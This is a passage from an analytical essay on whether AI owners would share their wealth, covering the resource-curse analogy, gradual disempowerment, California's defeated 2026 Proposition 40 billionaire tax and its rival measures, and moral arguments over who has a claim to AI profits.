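One response is to give people assets instead of promising them redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) found in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that land reform and education can help a democracy survive. Education would presumably help less if nobody needed educated workers, but shares or land might still help.

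These models were not designed with AI in mind. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models how various policies would affect inequality as AI goes from being a tool to automating every essential task. It shows what a policy could achieve once a government had adopted it, but not whether owners would let that happen.

### The intelligence curse and the oil states

The "intelligence curse" is the argument that AI could remove the financial incentive for governments and companies to invest in people. A government funded by taxes on workers gains from building schools, roads and reliable courts, because they make workers more productive. A company that needs skilled staff has to pay them well. If AI did the work instead, governments would get their money from AI companies and those companies would get it from their machines, so neither would profit from spending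 on ordinary people.

People might still prefer human teachers, for example, but parents without wages couldn't pay them, and the government would have no financial reason to.

The argument takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists call a country that lives on income from such resources a rentier state. Proponents expect the AI version to be worse because AI wouldn't eventually run out, as oil does, so its owners would have less reason to develop other industries. Even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, but AI might do those jobs too.

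Oil states vary more than the analogy suggests. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's health figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each then had the same ruler for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

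Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers built welfare states to survive a credible threat of revolt. If that is right, oil money removes one reason to look after people but leaves the fear of revolt, which also drives redistribution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Oman's experience would then give little reason to expect redistribution if AI makes revolt hopeless.

Norway shared its oil wealth without any such threat. It has saved its oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press for decades before it found oil. This fits a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

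Norway's experience is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a large resource income. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the Norwegian government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still depends on workers for much of the rest.

The analogy is also limited because oil income often goes straight to the government, while AI profits go to private companies first. A government that depended on a few AI companies for its revenue might become less responsive to citizens and more responsive to those companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that AI companies could threaten to cut off a whole country's access to important services, in effect a strike by owners. In the wider scenario, elites no longer depend on other people and have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning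 an unlikely but very bad outcome.

*Position* concludes that governments should pass AI taxes now, while they still have a reason to. Given the commitment problem, an early tax helps only if a later government can't easily repeal it, or if the money gives people some lasting power.

### Gradual disempowerment

The arguments so far concern owners or governments who choose not to share, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them. They say economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human labour to function. They think people underestimate the importance of this need for labour because no society has ever been without it.

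Governments depend on people in several ways. Workers supply most of the tax revenue. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law.

AI could replace people in each of these roles, often for good reasons. A government might automate its offices to save money or reduce corruption, and its army to keep up with a rival country. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Better surveillance might let the government stop protests before they grew. Over time the government would need its citizens' cooperation less and could ignore them more easily.

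Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, perhaps on a basic income, but have little influence over the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, since people with no power to defend the payments they live on could lose them.

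Owners might also lose control to AI systems. A company that insisted on human decisions could lose to competitors that let AI systems choose their investments and suppliers. As companies handed over these decisions, their owners would still hold the shares but have less and less control over what the companies did. Taxing these owners would not necessarily give the public that control.

The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This criticism is reasonable, because chip factories and power grids need stable societies, and a political breakdown might halt automation before it was complete. People might then keep some bargaining power, but they would suffer from the breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody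 has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the loss of power.

### Why owners might keep sharing

Philip Trammell, whose earlier essay predicted extreme inequality under full automation, is less pessimistic about the politics. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) accept that democracy and the welfare state may have grown partly because industry needed healthy, educated workers who could organise. But they think it is perhaps "too fatalistic" to conclude that both would disappear once workers were no longer needed. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour employers don't value much, including retired people and many disabled people.

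They also describe how such support could last among self-interested owners. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the courts that the other taxpayers already fund will make that person pay. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the courts would do the same to them. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work.

Existing welfare states show that a society will support people who don't produce anything, but they can't show what would happen if hardly anyone produced anything. People who work, or have worked, make up most of the electorate in these states. Retired people vote in large numbers, most of them paid taxes for decades, and younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one.

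Mutual enforcement may also depend on how many owners there are. No individual among millions of taxpayers can resist the courts, but a dozen owners who controlled most of a country's income could more easily agree to stop paying taxes. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that people may reasonably want a stronger guarantee than "a carefully constructed game among the wealthy". They rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people.

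Growth would make sharing cheaper. If automation multiplied output by ten, owners could give everybody today's average income for a tenth of the total. Some might do so out of kindness or to avoid trouble. But they would keep the other nine tenths, so they would have far more money than everyone else in any later dispute about the payments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, has appealed more directly to owners' self-interest. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI and possible remedies (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes his "pragmatic argument" that billionaires should support a good tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

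According to Axios, OpenAI in April suggested a public wealth fund and taxes on automated labour, and Musk has called for the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income".

Amodei's argument works in the second row of the table, where the majority is strong enough to force a change and the rich do better by offering one first. It fails in the third row, where nobody can make owners share. An owner who expected to reach that position soon might prefer to delay, and could even support a tax in public while waiting for the pressure to pass, so public statements from AI leaders are weak evidence that they would go on sharing once they got there. The argument does give owners a good reason to accept a moderate tax now if they are unsure how much power they will have.

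### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about taxes on owners as machines replace workers:

| View | What happens to taxes on owners | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median voter | They rise as the typical voter falls further below the average | Inequality rises and taxes don't, as has often happened |
| Threat of revolt | They rise while revolt is possible, then fall if repression becomes cheap | Owners without democratic constraints keep paying long after anyone could force them to |
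| Intelligence curse | They no longer pay for much that helps ordinary people, except where institutions were already strong | Weak democracies that live on AI revenue still fund schools and benefits |
| Gradual disempowerment | They may stay high on paper, but people lose the power to set them | Voters still change policy after AI does most government work |
| Mutual enforcement | They can stay high indefinitely | Large owners stop paying together, and the courts can't make them |
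| Amodei's pragmatic argument | They rise anyway, and owners who cooperate early get a better-designed tax | Owners resist for years and no harsher tax follows |

The median-voter view has the most evidence against it, at least in its simple form. Nobody can yet test the others properly, because every government still depends on human workers, officials and soldiers. Oil states are the closest test available, and their experience suggests that the institutions a country has before the oil money arrives matter a great deal.

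The views also differ on when people would lose their power. If the most pessimistic views are right, voters have more power now than they will later, so taxes or shared ownership would be easiest to win before automation has gone far. California's vote on a wealth tax took place in that early period, so it can show how well owners do against voters who still have jobs and can strike, but not how well they would do against voters without jobs or the power to strike.

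## How owners fought a wealth tax in California

On 3 November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires. California has between 200 and 250 billionaires, depending on the estimate, and together they own about $2 trillion. Many of the largest fortunes are in technology shares, including those of Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

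The tax was meant to fund health care, and the campaign was not mainly about AI. But the tax would have applied to the kind of wealth that AI has created so far, which is unsold shares that have risen in price.

### What the tax would have done

A union of health care workers, SEIU United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the measure. Three law professors and the economist Emmanuel Saez drafted it. They proposed it because a 2025 federal law cut funding for Medi-Cal, which provides health insurance to nearly 15 million low-income Californians. The union expected the state to lose about $100 billion in federal health funding over five years.

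Health care would have received 90% of the revenue, and education and food assistance the other 10%. The California Budget and Policy Center, a research group, pointed out that the tax would have paid for a few years of services, while the federal cuts had no end date.

Under the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed the tax, based on their worldwide net worth on 31 December 2026. A billionaire who moved to Texas in February would still have owed it, even on gains made there, but one who moved to California that month would not. The union filed the measure in October 2025, so anyone who wanted to avoid the tax had 77 days to leave.

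The 5% applied to the whole fortune, so a person with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. The rate rose gradually from zero between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, and each extra dollar in that range would have added 50 to 60 cents to the tax. The measure exempted land and buildings that people held directly, and most pensions.

Shares in private companies are hard to value because nobody trades them daily. The rules were:

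- The starting value was the company's book value (its assets minus its debts, according to its accounts) plus 7.5 times its average annual profit, multiplied by the owner's percentage.
- The company's value could not be lower than in any funding round or share sale within two years of the valuation date.
- The tax authority would presume that an owner's percentage of the company was at least as large as their percentage of the votes.
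- An owner with clear and convincing evidence that these rules gave too high a figure could challenge it, usually with a certified appraisal.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of a private AI company with a book value of $10 billion and no profits, and investors recently valued the company at $100 billion. Under the first rule, the stake is worth $1 billion, but the funding round raises that to $10 billion, for a tax of $500 million. If the founder also holds half of the votes, the presumption raises the stake's value to $50 billion and the tax to $2.5 billion, a quarter of the shares' actual $10 billion value. Critics emphasized this result. The drafters said the critics had misunderstood, because the founder could submit an appraisal. The drafters were probably right about a case this clear, though the founder would have had to prove the lower value.

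Listed shares were simpler to value, because the tax would have used their market price. An Anthropic co-founder with about $20 billion of stock who lived in California on 1 January would have owed roughly $1 billion.

Founders often have little cash, so the measure let people pay in five yearly instalments, with charges that added 15% to the bill. Someone whose tax was larger than all their publicly traded assets could instead put private shares into a deferral account and pay 5% of whatever they later took out or sold. They would have owed this even after leaving the state, and their heirs would have inherited the obligation. In effect, California would have held a non-voting claim on 5% of those shares, and its value would have risen or fallen with the company's.

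### Leaving the state

At least six billionaires announced that they had left California before the deadline, including Page, Brin and the investor Peter Thiel. According to the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, a critical analysis from a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, the six together had about $536 billion, nearly 30% of the wealth the measure would have taxed. At 5%, they would have owed about $27 billion.

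It is less clear that the state would have lost that $27 billion. Buying a house in Florida doesn't end a person's legal residence in California, and the state tax authority looks at many other ties. Supporters of the tax argued that hardly anyone could have legally changed their residence in 77 days. Hoover replied that people who were sure of winning a dispute over residence would have had no reason to spend so much on defeating the measure. The spending suggests that the departing billionaires had doubts, but it doesn't show that they would have lost.

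Other billionaires stayed. Zuckerberg promised to stay for another eight years, and Meta agreed to an arrangement that would have let him cover the bill while keeping his stake in the company, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, faced a tax bill of about $8 billion and said he was fine with it.

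Earlier studies differ widely on how readily rich people move in response to taxes. One study cited by the California Budget and Policy Center found that about 535 of nearly 67,000 affected taxpayers left California because it raised its top income tax rates in 2012. Wealth taxes seem to have larger effects. In Spain and Switzerland, where rates differ by region, a one-percentage-point difference in the annual rate changed the number of affected taxpayers by 8% to 10%.

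Multiplying that by five, which implies that 40% to 50% of California's billionaires would leave, treats a one-time tax like the Spanish and Swiss taxes, which recur every year. A single 5% tax costs about as much as a 0.25% annual tax over 20 years, which on the same evidence would drive out only 2% to 2.5% of them. The six who left were just under 3% of the state's billionaires, but they included the two richest, so the response was very large when measured by wealth. Revenue from a tax on so few people depends heavily on what two or three of them do.

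### How much the tax would have raised

| Estimate | Revenue from the tax | Later loss of income tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The measure's authors | About $100 billion over five years | Small |
| The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of billions of dollars | Probably less than $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution | About $40 billion | Enough to leave the state $25 billion worse off |

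The authors assumed that avoidance and evasion would remove only 10% of the taxable wealth. Hoover's estimate of $40 billion implies that owners of only about $800 billion in wealth would have paid. Excluding the six billionaires known to have left lowers the authors' estimate from $100 billion to about $73 billion. To reach $40 billion, Hoover has to assume further departures, more exempt assets or more successful disputes over valuations. The California Budget and Policy Center attributes most of the gap to different assumptions about how many billionaires had ended or would end their California residence.

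Hoover's claim of a net loss is more sensitive to its assumptions than its revenue estimate is. For a gain of $40 billion to become a loss of $25 billion, the lost income tax has to be worth $65 billion today. Hoover reaches that figure by assuming that the losses are permanent and grow every year. At an interest rate of 3%, losing $1 billion a year forever is worth about $33 billion today. If the loss also grows by 2% a year, it is worth $100 billion. Whether the state gains or loses therefore depends on modest changes in the assumptions.

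Billionaires also pay little income tax relative to their wealth. Page and Brin sold no stock in Google's parent company and took no dividends or pay from it in 2019, 2020 or 2023, so they probably owed no income tax on those holdings in those years. Saez and the economist Gabriel Zucman argued that even if every billionaire left California, the lost tax payments would take 25 years to exceed what the measure raised.

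By November the six had already left. If their moves were genuine, California would lose their income tax whether or not the wealth tax passed, unless its defeat persuaded them to return. Proposing the tax had caused that part of the loss, so that loss was a poor reason to vote against it. It does matter to anyone considering another wealth tax, because each proposal gives rich residents a new reason to leave.

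### Outspending the supporters

The main opposition committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported that opponents spent more than ten times as much as supporters. Campaigns over all 14 statewide measures on the same ballot spent nearly $1 billion, a record for state ballot measures, according to the Ceres Courier's *How the state voted on 14 propositions*.

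Opposing the tax cost the largest owners little compared with paying it. A person with $200 billion, roughly Zuckerberg's fortune, would have owed $10 billion, so giving $100 million to the opposition would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than one percentage point. By contrast, $100 billion shared among about 39 million Californians comes to roughly $2,600 each, so few individuals had much reason to give in support. Acemoglu's model of political influence predicts this imbalance when a few people have a lot at stake.

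Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, wrote that the tax was popular earlier in the year but that polls had turned against it before election day. Advertising may well have caused the drop, but the opponents also had arguments and allies that voters trusted, and it is impossible to separate these effects using a single campaign.

### Writing a rival law

The committee also backed measures to cancel the tax even if voters approved it. When two measures on a California ballot conflict and both pass, the one with more votes can override the other. Proposition 41 would have invalidated the tax because the tax exempted its revenue from the state's spending cap. It also required audits of programmes that receive money from new earmarked taxes.

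Proposition 42 goes further by barring new taxes on financial assets, business holdings, intellectual property and other personal property, and by restricting taxes based on where people lived before a law took effect. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* that billionaires supplied $159 million for it. Firefighters' and police officers' unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions, and Governor Gavin Newsom endorsed it.

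In the California Secretary of State's voter guide, supporters of the measure argued that it should be illegal to "tax our retirement and savings". Opponents called the measure a billionaire-funded trick. Proposition 40 applied only to billionaires and exempted most pensions, so it did not threaten ordinary retirement accounts. The fear was about taxes that somebody might propose later.

With nearly 60% of the expected votes counted, Proposition 42 led with 54%, and Yu and colleagues reported that it had apparently passed. Walters reported that Proposition 40 trailed by roughly 5 percentage points in the same count, and the Associated Press declared it defeated on 9 November. The state has until 11 December to certify the totals, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

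If a 5-point margin held, about one voter in 40 switching from no to yes would have been enough to pass the tax. Even then, the tax might not have survived, because the rival measure, Proposition 42, would probably still have had more votes.

It will also outlast the campaign. The legislature can no longer pass a wealth tax by itself, even one designed to meet the objections to Proposition 40. Voters still can, by amending the state constitution again. Legislators who wanted a different kind of wealth tax have therefore lost more than the union, which can still use a constitutional amendment, as it did this time, and plans to try again in 2028.

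California's constitution has limited taxes on real estate since voters passed Proposition 13 in 1978, but homeowners still pay about 1% of their home's assessed value every year. Founders pay no such yearly tax on their shares, and the legislature now cannot introduce one without asking voters first.

### Did the owners buy the result?

The union's campaign said billionaires had bought "a temporary victory". The spending makes this plausible, but the tax also had opponents who weren't defending their own fortunes. They included Newsom, both candidates to succeed him, Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the state's largest teachers' union.

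Some of them worried about how the state would divide the money. The teachers' union objected that one-time revenue couldn't provide lasting funding for schools. The most serious worry was that the tax could hurt the state budget. The richest 1% of Californians pay roughly 40% to 50% of the state's income tax, so if even a few of them left, the services the measure was meant to protect could suffer. A voter who accepted Hoover's figures could vote against the measure while still wanting billionaires to pay more.

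Hoover also warned that the legislature could later use a two-thirds vote to lower the $1 billion threshold or make the tax permanent. This seems overstated, because any change had to further the purposes of the act, and the constitutional amendment authorised only a one-time tax on billionaires. But Californians had some reason to doubt that the tax would be one-time. The temporary income tax increase of 2012 was still in force, because 63% of voters chose to extend it in 2016.

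LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes* (2026) noted that voters who rejected the tax on billionaires' assets approved a tax on high incomes the same day. That measure, Proposition 3, makes the 2012 increase permanent. Forecasts in 2016 estimated that the increase would raise $4 billion to $9 billion a year, so over a decade it could raise about as much as Proposition 40 would have. Voters in Washington state also rejected an attempt to repeal a new 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

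These results fit better with the claim that owners can defeat an unfamiliar tax when they spend heavily and a popular governor's party is divided. They are hard to reconcile with the broader claim that rich people can block any tax by spending enough. Voters have also rejected an income tax. In 2022 they voted down a higher rate on incomes above $2 million to pay for electric cars, after Newsom campaigned against it (Ronayne, 2022, *Environmental groups wanted to hit California's wealthy with an extra tax*). His opposition may have mattered as much in 2026 as owners' spending did.

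The choice between the two taxes matters a lot for AI wealth, though, because an income tax doesn't reach unsold shares. Californians kept the income tax, which misses most of the gains AI owners have made so far.

The vote also fits poorly with the theory that people vote for redistribution whenever they would receive more than they pay. Almost nobody in California would have paid this tax, yet in the Associated Press's voter poll, only about half of those with household incomes under $100,000 supported it, compared with about four in ten of those with higher incomes. Age made more difference than income, with a majority of voters under 30 voting yes and about seven in ten of those 65 and over voting no.

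### Surveys and the midterm elections

Public support for sharing AI wealth can look much stronger in surveys. In July 2026, 69% of respondents to one survey backed a 50% public stake in large AI companies, the same size of stake that a federal bill proposes. This idea drew far more support than a 5% tax, though it was far more radical.

But respondents gave that answer before facing a $333 million campaign against the idea. They didn't have to consider whether the companies would move, what would happen to their own retirement savings, or who would manage the shares. Proposition 40 was also popular before its opponents raised questions like these. The 69% is reasonable evidence that many Americans like the principle, but poor evidence that they would vote for a particular law after a long campaign.

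AI owners have also funded groups that back candidates, sometimes on opposing sides. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards. These groups mainly disagreed about regulation, so their spending is only indirect evidence of how AI owners would respond to a tax.

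### From one state to a whole country

Leaving California is much easier than leaving the United States. A billionaire who moves to Nevada keeps the same citizenship and can still run a company in San Francisco. The federal government taxes American citizens wherever they live, and giving up citizenship can trigger a tax bill. So a federal wealth tax would probably lose fewer taxpayers than California's would have. Newsom opposed the state tax because he thought it would put California at a disadvantage, but he supports a national minimum tax.

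The owners' other methods would work differently at the national level. The United States has no national ballot measures, so supporters of a tax could not bypass an unwilling legislature as the union did. Owners would only have to persuade enough members of Congress to block it. But writing their own protection into the federal constitution would be much harder than winning one majority vote in California, because an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states.

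The vote is even weaker evidence about a country where machines do most of the work. Most Californian voters had wages, and many believed that their public services depended on rich people staying. If wages disappeared, voters might care much more about taxing owners, but the state would also depend more on those owners.

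## The moral claims to AI wealth

The campaign for California's wealth tax mostly argued that health care needed money and billionaires could afford to provide it. Many people who want to share AI wealth go further and argue that part of it already belongs to somebody else. They give several reasons, which would justify quite different policies:

| Claim | How much it supports | Who should receive it | Ownership or a tax? |
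| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors and builders | Everything, or enough to attract investment | Shareholders and staff | Ownership, though not necessarily votes |
| Authors and artists | What a licence would have cost | Rights-holders worldwide | Licence fees |
| Human culture as a commons | Unclear | Everyone in the world | A tax could do it |
| Taxpayers | In proportion to public funding | The countries that paid | Shares, if the government asks for them when it pays |
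| Displaced workers | Their lost earnings | People who lost work, in any country | A tax |
| Luck and rent | Up to all of the rent | Nobody in particular | A tax |
| Power | Enough to limit owners' influence | Almost anyone, if widely spread | Ownership with votes, or breaking up companies |

### Investors and builders

Owners can argue that people own their labour and savings, that the owners used theirs to build AI companies without taking anything from anyone, and that the companies therefore belong to them.

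John Locke made the classic version of this argument in 1689, in a chapter called *Of Property*. He held that the world began as common property, but that people come to own the apples they pick or the field they plough by mixing their labour with them. They don't need everybody's permission, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others.

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. He asked why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea should own the sea rather than lose the juice. But he kept a version of Locke's condition that taking something unowned must not leave others worse off because they can no longer use it, unless the taker compensates them.

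One of Nozick's examples fits AI companies well. A medical researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thinks this wrongs nobody, because other people can still get the chemicals. Similarly, when a company trains a model on public web pages, other people can still use those pages.

Nozick does limit inventors' rights, suggesting that a patent should last only about as long as someone else would probably have taken to have the same idea. Several companies now build models of similar ability, so his argument might justify very short patents on AI methods. It wouldn't give the public a share of any company's model, because rivals can still build their own.

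Owners also argue, more practically, that expected profit encourages investment that benefits everyone. In *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that AI investment makes workers more productive and raises their pay. He would tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them and leave the investment untaxed.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) accepts part of this. He thinks the purpose of unequal incomes is to cover the cost of training and attract people to where society needs them, not to reward moral worth. People who follow the rules of a just economy have a right to what they are due under its rules, which include its taxes. On this view, owners can claim whatever return it takes to get them to invest.

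The return investors need from a successful company can be larger than it seems, because it must also cover their losses on companies that fail. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail. To earn 10% a year over five years on the whole $10 billion, they need the survivor to be worth about $16 billion. If it is worth $50 billion, they have received about $34 billion more than they needed. But if they had expected only one company in thirty to succeed, they would have needed about $48 billion from it, and hardly any of the gain would be surplus.

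The practical argument is stronger for letting investors profit than for giving them control. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic without getting voting rights, though they also expected to sell it computing power.

### The people whose work trained the models

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. He argued that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on what tens of millions of people have written and made, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* calls the tax a reasonable form of compensation.

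An individual author can argue that people who use someone else's property without permission owe compensation, and that a company did this when it copied her book. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from two allegedly pirated datasets. That came to about $3,000 per work before costs, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The settlement was a record for a copyright case, but only about 0.14% of Anthropic's value at its offering price.

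The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, suggest that similar claims by website owners could total hundreds of billions of dollars or even more than a trillion, since there are more than a billion websites. That seems doubtful, because the settlement concerned pirated copies, whereas most website owners let anyone read their pages. American courts may also decide that training is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic told a court that such a ruling would foster innovation and expand access to knowledge, according to Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026).

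Even if authors win, they may be able to claim only licence fees. In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), the political theorist Furendal argues that a good licensing system could compensate artists without changing who owns the companies. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* describes a December 2025 Indian government paper proposing that developers pay registered rights-holders in proportion to revenue.

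Nobody has settled how large the payments should be. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that models would be worthless without the public's data. But models would also be worthless without chips or electricity. If every indispensable supplier could claim a model's full value, the claims would add up to several times that value.

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes a more precise method from Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez. It uses scaling laws, which relate the amount of training data to a model's performance, to help estimate what all the data is worth. It then uses the mix of sources in the training data to suggest how to divide the money.

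Authors could also take payment in shares. An internal Anthropic memo from 2021, made public through the lawsuit over pirated books, proposed giving data producers equity in proportion to their contribution. Its author is unknown, but Dario Amodei commented in the margins. RadicalxChange reports that no AI company has done this, and argues that none can afford to while its competitors train for free. The facial recognition company Clearview AI set a precedent when its settlement gave the people it had harmed a 23% stake.

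A broader argument is that all of human culture is a commons, like a shared pasture. Someone who fences off a pasture for profit owes something to the people who shared it, and on this view AI companies owe a similar debt because they have in effect fenced off what humanity wrote and drew. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that private ownership of land created this kind of debt, and he proposed giving everyone a grant at age 21.

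The difficulty is that copying a text doesn't use it up. Locke wrote that nobody could feel injured by another man's drinking when a whole river remained. Furendal replies that the first companies got their data when it was uniquely cheap. Since then, AI-written pages have filled the web, and AI has threatened the income of the news sites that paid people to write. This is a good argument for compensating publishers but a weaker one for compensating everyone, partly because it relies on a prediction that models trained on AI-written text would deteriorate, but models have improved a great deal since 2024.

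Locke's account of English common land gives the claimants some help. He wrote that nobody could enclose this land without the other commoners' consent, because the law had set it aside for them. But it belonged to "this country, or this parish", not to all mankind. The same reasoning would protect groups that had agreed on how to share their work. It is harder to apply to the programmers who answered each other's questions on the forum Stack Overflow, because its terms of service made their answers the company's property, and the company sold AI developers access to them.

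Neither the authors' argument nor the commons argument supports a payment to Americans alone. Sanders's office estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. It would pay the full amount to an American who has never published anything but nothing to a Nigerian novelist. The same money shared among everyone on Earth would come to about $42 each. If humanity has a claim to half of these companies, Americans' share of that claim is about 2% of the companies' stock.

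Furendal concludes that the commons argument justifies sharing the gains from AI, but that a basic income or a capital grant might be enough, with the companies still in private hands.

### Taxpayers

Universities produced most notable AI models until the mid-2010s, when training became too expensive for them. Public money paid for much of that research. A private investor who had paid for the early work would own shares in the result, so perhaps the public should too.

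The comparison is weak for ordinary research grants, because governments usually fund research so that anyone can use it, and they get a return through taxes if the economy grows. It is stronger for subsidies to particular companies. Michel lists energy credits for projects that power data centres, federal money for chips, and cash grants and property-tax reductions from some states. He would end all of these subsidies instead of taxing AI. That would stop the public's claim from growing but wouldn't repay what the public has already spent.

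The size of this claim depends on how much the public paid and how early. If a government had supplied 5% of a company's funding on the same terms as other investors, it would own about 5% of the company. Any money owed under this claim would belong to the countries that paid, including Canada, which supported some of the early work on neural networks.

Governments can avoid the dispute by asking for shares in return for public money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that the Trump administration has used public money to buy stakes in more than twenty companies. RadicalxChange thinks the case for public ownership is strongest in countries that build their own AI with public money, because their taxpayers are already the investors.

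### Displaced workers

The 2021 memo at Anthropic warned that AI companies were concentrating profits "while in the long run making the human labor obsolete". If the owners of these companies gain at workers' expense, and people who gain at others' expense should compensate them, then the owners owe compensation to the workers AI replaces.

Nozick would disagree. He says that someone who starts making what you sell and competes with you has not worsened your position in the way that matters, even if you lose money. Michel disputes that workers are losing at all. He argues that spreadsheets freed accountants for better-paid analysis, and that labour's share of national income has stayed around 70% for almost a century. That figure is based on his preferred measure, while the official measure of labour's share in nonfarm business is at a record low.

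Rawls gives workers a better argument, because he judges economic rules by how the worst-off do under them. Rules that left displaced workers without support could fail that test even if no employer had wronged anyone.

But AI companies may not receive most of the gain. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year, and her client replaces her with software that costs $6,000. The client saves $54,000. If the AI company gave her all its revenue from the sale, that would cover only a tenth of her loss. This suggests taxing everyone who gains from automation, including the businesses that use AI and their customers.

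The money from AI should go to people who lost work, whatever country they live in. A dividend of $1,000 for everyone would give a translator who lost work far too little, and would also pay people who had lost nothing. But compensation for lost wages would not help a teenager who never gets a first job.

### Luck and rent

Founders owe part of their success to talent and good timing. Rawls wrote that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of natural abilities, and that even the effort people make depends on their abilities and opportunities. If owners don't deserve these advantages, the state may seem entitled to take whatever they earn through them.

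The argument that founders don't deserve their talents applies equally to nurses, so it doesn't single out AI. It also doesn't establish who should get the money, since nobody else deserves it either. Rawls allows inequalities that improve the prospects of the worst-off, rather than concluding that the state should take everything people haven't deserved, so incentives still matter.

The economic argument about rent avoids the question of desert. Investors would have put their money in without the rent, so taxing it shouldn't discourage them. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write that "taxing rents involves no efficiency cost", in a passage quoted in *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which he discloses in *Future tax policy* (2026).)

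In principle, this supports taxing rent at up to 100% and not taxing the normal return, but a government that sees the $50 billion company that succeeded can't observe the odds its investors faced.

### Power

It may be right to limit some fortunes even if their owners deserve them. Very rich people can buy political influence, and self-government requires citizens to have a roughly equal say.

Rawls proposed inheritance and gift taxes "not to raise revenue" but to prevent concentrations of power. He wrote that beyond some limit, representative government survives "in appearance only", and he left that limit to political judgment and "plain hunch". His argument could justify taking a great deal from a few owners and nothing from millions of small ones. On this argument, it matters little who gets the money, provided that it doesn't go to another small group.

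Furendal thinks this argument, unlike the others, requires a change in ownership. A company that pays high taxes can still threaten to move or stop investing, and so deter governments from passing laws that voters want. Public owners would have a say in whether the company moves or stops investing.

They would need enough votes to use it. If a public fund held half of Anthropic's profit-bearing shares, the founders' single share could still outvote the fund on matters that go to stockholders generally. Governments could instead break up large companies or restrict shares with special voting rights. Rawls thought that either widely spread private property or public ownership of firms could be just.

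A state that owned the AI companies might become too powerful itself. Furendal acknowledges that a political elite could abuse public ownership if the state isn't democratically controlled. Participants in RadicalxChange's discussions worried that people who were paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies used it.

### When democracies taxed the rich heavily

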